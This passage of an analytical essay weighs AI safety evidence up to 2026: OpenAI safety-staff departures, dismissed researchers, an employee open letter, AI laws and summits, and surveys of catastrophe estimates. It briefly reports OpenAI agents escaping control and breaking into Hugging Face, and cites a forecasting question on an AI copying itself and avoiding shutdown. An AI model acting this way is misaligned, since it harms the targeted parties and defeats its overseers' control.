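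The change also makes warnings harder to compare over time, because some later ones may have come from people who would previously have kept quiet. A rise in warnings therefore does not prove that conduct got worse.

### Staff numbers and ordinary turnover

People leave every company, so departures of safety staff matter if they are faster than those of other staff. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The investment firm SignalFire later estimated that OpenAI kept 67% of its staff for two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate, about 18% of staff leave in a year, so a group of 30 would normally lose five or six people. The safety group lost about 14 in less than a year.

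The comparison has weaknesses. Kokotajlo had resigned in protest, and he decided who counted as working on AGI safety. His total also includes people who left for ordinary reasons. Schulman, for instance, said that OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in alignment and that he wanted to return to technical work. But even if four or five of the 14 should not have been counted, the losses would be well above normal.

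The 2026 departures are less clearly unusual. The safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam left OpenAI around the time of the Preparedness dispute. Its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer also left then, which suggests that a wider management upheaval was part of the cause.

A public resignation is also weaker evidence of recklessness at a larger company. Suppose a careful company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of resigning in public alarm. The chance that at least one will do so in a given year is 92%. At a reckless company of the same size, where each employee is three times as likely to resign this way, it is over 99.9%. At least one such resignation is therefore only about 1.09 times as likely at the reckless company. The number of resignations is more informative, because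 the careful company would average two or three a year and the reckless one seven or eight. Coxon's counts as one resignation in this calculation, even though more than 100 million people saw his posts.

Where departing staff go also matters. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. When an alignment researcher leaves OpenAI for another developer, the world keeps their expertise. The move may still do harm if it leaves the less careful company with fewer people who will object. It can also intensify the race between developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and Anthropic became another leading developer competing with OpenAI.

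### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. *The Wall Street Journal* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had damaged a culture in which people could disagree openly about safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

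OpenAI answered that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI does not say what the breach was.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. All three had written publicly about the dangers of AI for weeks, and in September Korbak had said he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. If OpenAI had wanted to silence them, it could have acted sooner. But the case resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and another researcher for alleged leaks, according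 to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his "leak" was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without details that OpenAI has chosen not to release. But whatever the three did, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to be more guarded. That is a problem for an evaluator such as METR, which gets much of its information from talking to staff.

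### The letter from those who stayed

People who leave are self-selected, so it helps to know what those who stay believe. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It says that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

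By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
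| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of employees who signed understate support among the people who build the models, because the totals include staff in sales, law and other departments. Still, most employees did not sign. OpenAI's staff have done far more when they felt strongly. In November 2023, over 700 of about 770 threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back.

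Employees also risked little by signing, because their chief executives supported the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, Dario Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of individual conviction than a thousand signatures against the companies' wishes would have been. Almost a quarter of the first signers still withheld their names, perhaps because they feared hostility from outside or did not know that their employers would approve.

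The endorsements show that the leading companies would accept, at least in principle, a government role in setting the pace. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* notes that cynics think big AI companies talk about danger to attract rules that keep out new competitors. A limit on the most advanced systems would restrict the leaders first, which counts against this suspicion, but it might also stop rivals from catching up. Either way, the companies gave up nothing by endorsing a request to prepare.

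Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought that it was "softpedaling" and should have mentioned the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz replied that stronger words would have lost many signatures. The mild wording allowed people with a wide range of opinions to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee who signed was against stopping. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signers did not want a pause. By November the disagreement had sharpened. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that over two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep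 developing the most advanced models at all.

Mowshowitz said the letter noticeably increased his hope of survival, because he had not known that such a statement could win this much support. Kokotajlo also became more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Their reaction makes sense for anyone who had expected employees to stay silent or rivals to refuse to cooperate. The letter should be more alarming to anyone who had thought the people building AI were relaxed about it.

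### One company, the industry or the risk

The departures of 2024 are mainly evidence about OpenAI. Its safety staff left at an unusual rate, and Leike complained about that company's priorities. He and Schulman then moved to a competitor to do alignment work, which they probably would not have done if they had thought all developers were equally careless.

The warnings of 2026 are more about the industry than about any one company. Coxon accused two companies, and the letter's signers came from at least four and described the same pressure on all of them. But anyone who had already taken the race into account should change their estimate only a little. The warnings also prompted one another, and many followed the Hugging Face attack, so they are not independent evidence.

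The departures and warnings are weakest as evidence about the risk itself. Insiders know the models better than outsiders do, so their fear deserves some weight. But people who think AI could kill everyone are especially likely to join a safety team, and a safety researcher who says so in a resignation letter may have believed it before taking the job. It would be more informative if many people who had joined without such fears, such as engineers hired to make models more capable, became alarmed after seeing what the models could do.

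## Public attention, politics and law

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" turned to the American government because no company can slow the whole field by itself. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected little from governments or the public. His point 43 describes people who dismiss warnings and wait for experimental evidence. ChatGPT came out that November, and within a year heads of government were discussing whether humanity could lose control of AI.

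### Open letters and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. A week after the letter, Yudkowsky, who thought six months was far too short, argued in *Time* for a worldwide moratorium with no end date. In an interview recorded the next day, he said he had assumed that the idea had no popular support, but "maybe I assumed incorrectly," because friends had since told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it.

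The interviewer wondered whether campaigners should save their effort for a more dangerous model, in case the public came to see their warnings as false alarms. Yudkowsky answered that by then people might have built weaker models into everything, making a halt harder. He has been right about the politics so far, since a halt in 2026 would hurt many more customers and shareholders than one in 2023. But the interviewer also had a point, because the 2026 attack on Hugging Face did more than the letter to persuade company leaders to slow down.

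A second, much shorter statement in May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The statement called for no particular action, so they could sign it without giving anything up.

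On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares of MIRI called most of these requests "fine asks" but thought company policies could not address some of the main priorities at all.

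The declaration placed no limits on anyone. In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), one reader called it vague and noted that it barely mentioned the problem of control. According to an account of the summit quoted by another reader, participants hardly discussed agents, probably because agents still worked too poorly to worry anyone. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

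### The Habryka–Soares dialogue

That November, Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to work out how much more hopeful all this should make them (Habryka and Soares 2023, *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*). They agreed on most of the facts, and neither thought that governments were taking the danger seriously yet.

Habryka was wary of the excitement. He had seen similar excitement when Elon Musk took up the subject and when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became involved, and both had turned out badly. Governments were setting up bodies to measure AI and attaching the word "safety" to many things, but they had not made any company do anything differently. Still, he thought their behaviour was compatible with a serious response in the near future, much more so than he had expected.

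Habryka's larger hope was that governments would slow AI even if officials did not understand the danger. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that a society superb at strangling innovation had finally met a problem it could solve that way. Many things become harder and more expensive to build over time, and Habryka saw semiconductors as a rare exception. He thought humanity might gain ten years if governments merely treated AI and computer chips as they treat other industries. He suggested using that time to make people more intelligent or to simulate human brains on computers, and admitted that his plans lacked detail. He also hoped that newcomers would find an approach he and his friends had missed, because the danger was now much easier to explain.

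Soares agreed that ten years were worth having. Governments were paying the issue more lip service than he had predicted, and he guessed that this had doubled the odds of survival, "from ~0% to ~0%". He then questioned even the doubling, because he had already allowed for a response like that of the Uranium Committee, which the American government set up in 1939 to study nuclear chain reactions. The committee achieved little, but the work later grew into the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Soares thought the events of 2023 were first steps that might or might not lead to more.

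Soares doubted that regulation would gain much time. He thought a regulator usually needs decades, and sometimes one or two disasters, to get from demanding paperwork to making something illegal in practice. A rule about large amounts of computing power could also become useless once somebody discovered a more efficient way to train models. Habryka replied that rules based on tests of a model's abilities might survive such a discovery, and Soares agreed that they would be somewhat more robust. Soares also said that regulators choose odd targets, obstructing new drugs but not the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

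He was also not confident that anyone would use the time well. He had watched people work on alignment for ten years and was not impressed. He expected newcomers to end up working on interpretability and testing, while the approaches he thought had a chance would take 30 to 50 years.

Habryka hoped that the shock of powerful AI would push humanity into a more sensible course. Soares replied that a shock rarely fixes a system that was nowhere near working beforehand. He argued that COVID failed to make governments prepare properly for the next pandemic because they were so far from doing so when it began. He had once made the same mistake about American politics. Around 2012 he correctly noticed great pressure on the two main parties, but wrongly expected them to realign in a direction he would like.

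Soares's argument depends on how far people were from a sensible course. Habryka thought they might be close, because they only had to avoid building something. To test this, the two asked whether people who had understood the arguments wanted to stop. Habryka could not think of a clear example of someone who understood them and did not want to stop. Soares pointed to Musk, who had worried about AI for years but had settled on the idea that an AI that valued truth would keep humans around as a source of it. Soares concluded that people find the arguments difficult, even if they may seem obvious to those already convinced.

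### How the forecasts turned out

The two men made several forecasts that can now be compared with events up to December 2026:

| Forecast in November 2023 | Whose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would change little within a year, but might act quite differently in two or three | Habryka | The leading developers kept scaling up their models, and the first substantial pauses came in summer 2026 |
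| AGI risk was somewhat likely to become a major topic in a presidential debate | Habryka | It did not in 2024 |
| 35% that Altman, Amodei and Musk would ask, within two years, to be shut down together with everyone else | Habryka | They did not |
| The three would answer "but china" | Soares | Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with a demand to keep advanced chips from China |
| People were closer to an international speed limit on AI than to a real pause | Soares | Company leaders proposed limits on pace in 2026, and none proposed a general halt |
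| He would be "a little but not terribly surprised" if governments became serious, by his standard, within three years | Soares | They had not by November 2026 |

The 35% forecast is the most useful because it had a number and a deadline. A good test came in October 2025, just before the deadline, when a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. None of the three signed it. Ten months after the deadline, all three publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, but wanting the whole field to go slower still falls short of asking the authorities to close one's own company.

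This result should have moved Habryka some way towards Soares. Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance that the three were frightened enough to want a halt, a 60% chance that they would ask for one within two years if they were, and a 10% chance that they would if they were not. These assumptions give the 35% he stated. When the two years passed without such a request, his estimate that they were that frightened should have fallen from 50% to about 31%.

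Soares's forecast of a speed limit looks impressive now. He said in 2023 that such a limit would gain little time and offer little protection, and critics made almost the same complaint about the waiting periods Amodei proposed in November 2026. His guess about governments is harder to assess because he gave no probability and reserved the right to say that governments were still several levels short of serious even if they appeared to be trying much harder.

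They also disagreed about what the heads of AI companies would do if they controlled the only project in the world. Habryka gave about a 20% chance that they would shut it down immediately, and about a 40% chance that something would eventually frighten them into it. Soares gave lower figures. He thought people who ignore their first two misgivings stop having them, and that anyone who has promised the public that a project is safe finds it very hard to admit otherwise. Habryka added that people who have ignored several warnings and then suffer real harm sometimes overreact.

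No such project exists, so nobody can check these figures. The pauses of 2026 give each man some support, because the companies stopped when their agents escaped but started again within weeks.

Soares could hardly think of a team that had abandoned its own technology out of fear, apart from a rumour about researchers who had begun to make mirror-image bacteria. A public example followed in December 2024, when 38 researchers, some of whom had been working towards mirror-image life, warned in *Science* that it could be catastrophic and argued that nobody should create it. Their decision shows that scientists can abandon a technology before it causes any harm, but they had no product to sell and no rival was about to create it first.

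### What the laws and agreements require

Since 2023, governments have done more than Soares's lip service, but much of it is voluntary:

| Measure | What it asks for | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters, March and May 2023 | A six-month pause; priority for the risk of extinction | No |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | International cooperation on understanding the risks | No |
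| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
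| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties for large developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's therapy law, August 2025 | Nobody may offer AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist | Yes, but it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | Communication about AI incidents and a regular dialogue | It limits neither country's AI development |

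The European law is the strongest. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, in a serious case, restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. The law applies to American companies that sell in Europe, but it cannot stop them from building a model and using it in the United States. If the Commission kept a leading model off the market because of a danger that its developer denied, that would be much better evidence than the law's existence.

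California's law makes only the current version of a company's safety framework legally binding, and the company may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to withdraw its pledge to pause, as it did in practice. The fines are also small, since a million-dollar fine is about 1/80,000 of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The law's main effect is probably to make it harder for a company to break its own rules secretly.

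Both laws also depend partly on computing-power thresholds, which Soares feared a more efficient training method could bypass. European officials have some protection against this because they can also classify a model as high-risk based on its abilities.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which ended the only nationwide requirement that companies report their largest training runs.

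On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that replaced some of this with promises. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The companies had kept about half of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

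The channel between the United States and China is an equally weak constraint, but it may matter more because American developers often cite China as the reason they cannot stop, and no domestic law can remove that reason. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold their next exchange by November. Neither government accepted a limit on AI development. Governments would need such contacts to agree on a limit later, but they would also need them to avoid accidents while racing, so the channel is only slight evidence that a limit is coming.

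### What the public thinks

Yudkowsky's friends were right about public opinion in 2023. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement on extinction that researchers had signed in May. Later polls suggest that people remain uneasy. In a Pew survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

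People can agree with a pollster about an issue without voting on it, and politicians care more about which issues decide votes. One of Barnett's critics proposed forecasts to settle their disagreement, apparently including one on how many Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. Barnett replied that even if fewer than 10% did, regulation could still be strict and well designed. That is true of technical subjects that officials handle quietly, but it is less likely when a rule would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal of money, because they will lobby against it and politicians will need a reason to resist them.

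Surveys of audiences at talks are much less reliable than polls. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who thought the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed when asked the same question about priorities in 2024.

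Of the 15 audience members who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are small, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the newcomers' response counts against Soares's view in 2023 that people find the danger hard to grasp. A reader of *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* had suggested that ordinary people might grasp it more easily than company leaders, because most people who hear that something could kill everyone conclude that nobody should build it, while entrepreneurs are used to thinking that they can solve any problem themselves. The reader therefore thought public opinion was much more likely to change than the developers' views.

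Public concern still has to reach people with power. Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people were discussing extreme risks more and no longer systematically ridiculing them. But he doubted that decision-makers who had heard of the danger imagined it vividly enough to take unusual steps.

### Whether the pessimists misjudged governance

In late 2023 an OpenAI employee wrote on LessWrong that before ChatGPT, pessimists had been far too gloomy about governance, and that he and others had told them so at the time. He thought they should revise their views more than they had. He took the mistake as a sign that they trusted their own theories too much, and perhaps that they were wrong about how suddenly AI would become dangerous or how likely it was to kill everyone.

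Barnett went further, arguing that many stories about AI risk are based on the assumption that humanity will not pay attention, and that Biden's executive order and similar measures had shown this to be false. He expected rules to become stricter as AI affected more of people's lives. Because he thought regulation was coming anyway, he wanted people worried about AI to work on making regulation good instead of campaigning for more of it.

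Several of them accepted part of the criticism. One of Barnett's readers admitted that he and much of the community had been wrong about how much regulation there would be and how soon. On LessWrong, a former pessimist about policy replied to the OpenAI employee that, to his surprise, some developments had alarmed people enough to change the political landscape. He had decided to put less trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works when no clear model supported them. But he thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been justified, because governments might still make matters worse.

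Others questioned whether the regulation had come about without deliberate effort. One reader told Barnett that people worried about AI had put a huge effort into these policies, so their success was a reason to continue. Another drew a comparison with China, where such worries had less influence. China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms before ChatGPT, and in 2023 it required companies to test their generative models for bad behaviour. The European Union had also begun its AI Act before extinction became a common concern. This reader concluded that governments would have regulated AI even without these worries, but that Biden's order would probably have focused much less on catastrophic risks.

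Trump removed that order's rules on catastrophic risk on his first day in office, which would have been hard if public demand had produced them. The federal government has not replaced them with anything binding, though AI has become far more important since. This counts against Barnett's forecast of steadily stricter rules, although Europe and some American states have moved that way. One of his critics warned in 2023 that the trend might stall or reverse.

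One pessimist also gave Barnett a more basic reply. He said the recent measures had encouraged him only slightly, by making it a little more likely that governments would eventually agree to halt AI development. Little short of a halt would reduce his alarm much without the scientific understanding that engineers normally have of a dangerous project. He suspected that he and Barnett disagreed about how hard alignment is. If so, the same law can reasonably reassure Barnett but not him, because requiring companies to describe their tests achieves little if nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

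That reply defends the pessimists' estimate of the danger but not their forecast. They expected politicians to ignore the subject and the public to reject a halt, and they were wrong about both. They were closer to right in expecting that governments would not stop a leading company from building a dangerous model. The OpenAI employee's criticism is therefore strongest against the pessimists' confidence in predicting what people will do. It is weaker against their technical arguments, which would have to be judged on separate evidence.

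MIRI did change its own plans. It had been a technical research organisation for most of its history, but by the end of 2024 it had turned to public outreach, as *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* notes. It also began to work on policy. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that a political solution, though also unlikely, had a better chance.

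Some critics think campaigning of this kind does harm. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people who warned that superintelligent AI was achievable and immensely powerful ended up inspiring the founding of OpenAI and other leading developers. They are now telling Western governments the same thing, and a government that believes them may decide it has to build superintelligence first. Trump has shown some sign of this, adopting the term "super intelligence" while promising not to slow its development.

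Soares had noticed the same difficulty with his own comparison. He hoped governments would progress from something like the Uranium Committee to something like the Manhattan Project, meaning that they would become competent and determined. But the Manhattan Project's scientists were trying to build the weapon, and he remarked that a government would lose nearly everything of value if it listened to its AI scientists only as well as the American government had listened to its physicists.

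## How stated estimates have moved since 2022, and why

If the conduct of AI safety is good evidence about catastrophe, people who have watched it closely should have changed their estimates. The most reliable way to check is to survey similar groups with the same question over several years, though researchers seldom ask respondents why their answers changed. Some individuals have explained why they changed their estimates, but they are self-selected.

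### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, keeps the topic vague in the invitation, and pays them to respond. The main question, which has no deadline, is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

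| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | About 700 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

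AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, when Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarised them. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, which exaggerates how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents near the middle choose the higher figure. The mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2024 the share was 51% across three versions of the main question combined.

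The samples also differ. AI Impacts recruited from six venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so those two groups are not fully comparable. The 2023 and 2024 groups are closer, but the response rate fell by a third. AI Impacts also thinks its latest sample has too few researchers from frontier developers, who see the most capable models first, because those companies publish less than they used to.

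The timing of the rise in the median does not fit well with faster progress in AI as the explanation. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their forecast of machines that can do everything by 12 years, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. A year later, they brought the forecast forward by only another five years, and the median doubled. They may have needed time to work out what faster progress meant for the risk, or something else may have worried them.

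The series does not reflect conduct in 2025 and 2026. Researchers last answered after the Bletchley summit and the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, but before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Some critics think the survey questions themselves produce the worry. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's perspective, as reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When a different survey asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about their concerns, only about 3% raised existential risk (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that only 4% of the people invited to that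 survey replied. The 3% figure is also compatible with sizeable estimates of extinction risk, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

Dietterich's objection applies more to how high the estimates are than to how they have changed. AI Impacts has kept the wording almost unchanged, so if the wording inflates estimates, it should have done so by about the same amount every year.

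People often misquote the result. For example, Aaron Scher of MIRI said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. But the question also covers outcomes in which everyone survives and humanity permanently loses power, and nobody knows how much of the 10% researchers assigned to those outcomes.

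### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asks about a different kind of catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament, it asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. It put a similar question to a new panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
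|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| AI experts | 12% | 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, 10% if it is rapid |

The superforecasters' estimate has barely changed in four years, although different people took part. The experts' figures are much harder to compare, because the tournament recruited partly from people who already studied existential risk, the later panel is broader, and each of the experts' 2026 figures is conditional on a particular rate of progress.

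These estimates are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10% either, because the definitions differ. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would meet only the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, while a permanent AI takeover that killed no one would meet only AI Impacts'. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 were lower, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Even without the most extreme 5% at each end, individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

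The superforecasters still put the risk of catastrophe at a few per cent, even though they expect AI to advance rapidly. They had earlier underestimated its progress, giving AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. By spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone who expects rapid progress will therefore expect disaster only if they also believe that powerful AI will be hard to control or that people will handle it badly.

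People who work professionally on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. People often enter the field because they think the risk is high, so these figures tell us little about how the evidence would change an open-minded newcomer's estimate.

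### What would change forecasters' minds

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how much an event would change their estimates. For its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

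One of the best questions the two groups found was about what AI can do rather than how people behave: whether METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow their 20-percentage-point gap by about one point. Weeks of discussion did not bring them much closer either, so most of their disagreement was about things that neither group expected to learn by 2030.

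A related study by the institute, *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about events that would change their minds. Superforecasters then judged the resulting questions to be, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Much of the news that people follow closely may therefore be of little use for estimating p(doom).

The 2026 panel's answers show how much a larger development could matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines slow progress as AI being only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work by then. The median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid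 progress. An expert who shares these median estimates and gives rapid progress a one in four chance should now put the overall chance by 2100 at 4%, assuming for simplicity that progress will otherwise be slow. That estimate would rise to 10% if progress proved rapid and fall to 2% if it proved slow.

Neither scenario specifies how companies or governments behave, so the panel's figures do not show how much their conduct would change the risk. But the written explanations suggest that speed matters partly because of conduct. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protecting people before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The panel's forecasts suggest that governments will have the chance to react to a smaller disaster. The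 median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

The panel also considered when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was an even chance by 2030. Some of those who expected it sooner took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous. Some who expected it later saw the same decision as a reason for governments to do less, since they would not need to act if companies held back voluntarily.

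### Surveys from the autumn of 2026

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller survey of 103 people who had written AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, covers what is probably the same survey and reports that over half wanted to slow or stop that development.

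Cybernews also asked whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Even so, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

The Cybernews survey does not establish that researchers became more cautious during 2026, even though only 34% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey preferred slower progress. AI Impacts asked which global pace would make people most optimistic about the next five years, while Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. Cybernews had 103 respondents, and even a perfectly random sample of that size could easily be nine or ten points out. It also asked how plausible a danger was, not how probable, so its figures cannot extend AI Impacts' series.

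The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). The newspaper had not asked them before, so their answers can't show whether estimates have changed.

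### People who gave a revision and a reason

In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of how the past year had changed members' views, one member said he had lowered his estimate of catastrophe from about 30% to 25%. His main reason was that GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, which he had not predicted. A change of that size corresponds to seeing evidence about 1.3 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. GPT-4's abilities had not surprised him much, and his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive stayed the same. He was about to join the new British institute, so he had a personal stake in its success, but he had also made a career decision based on his view.

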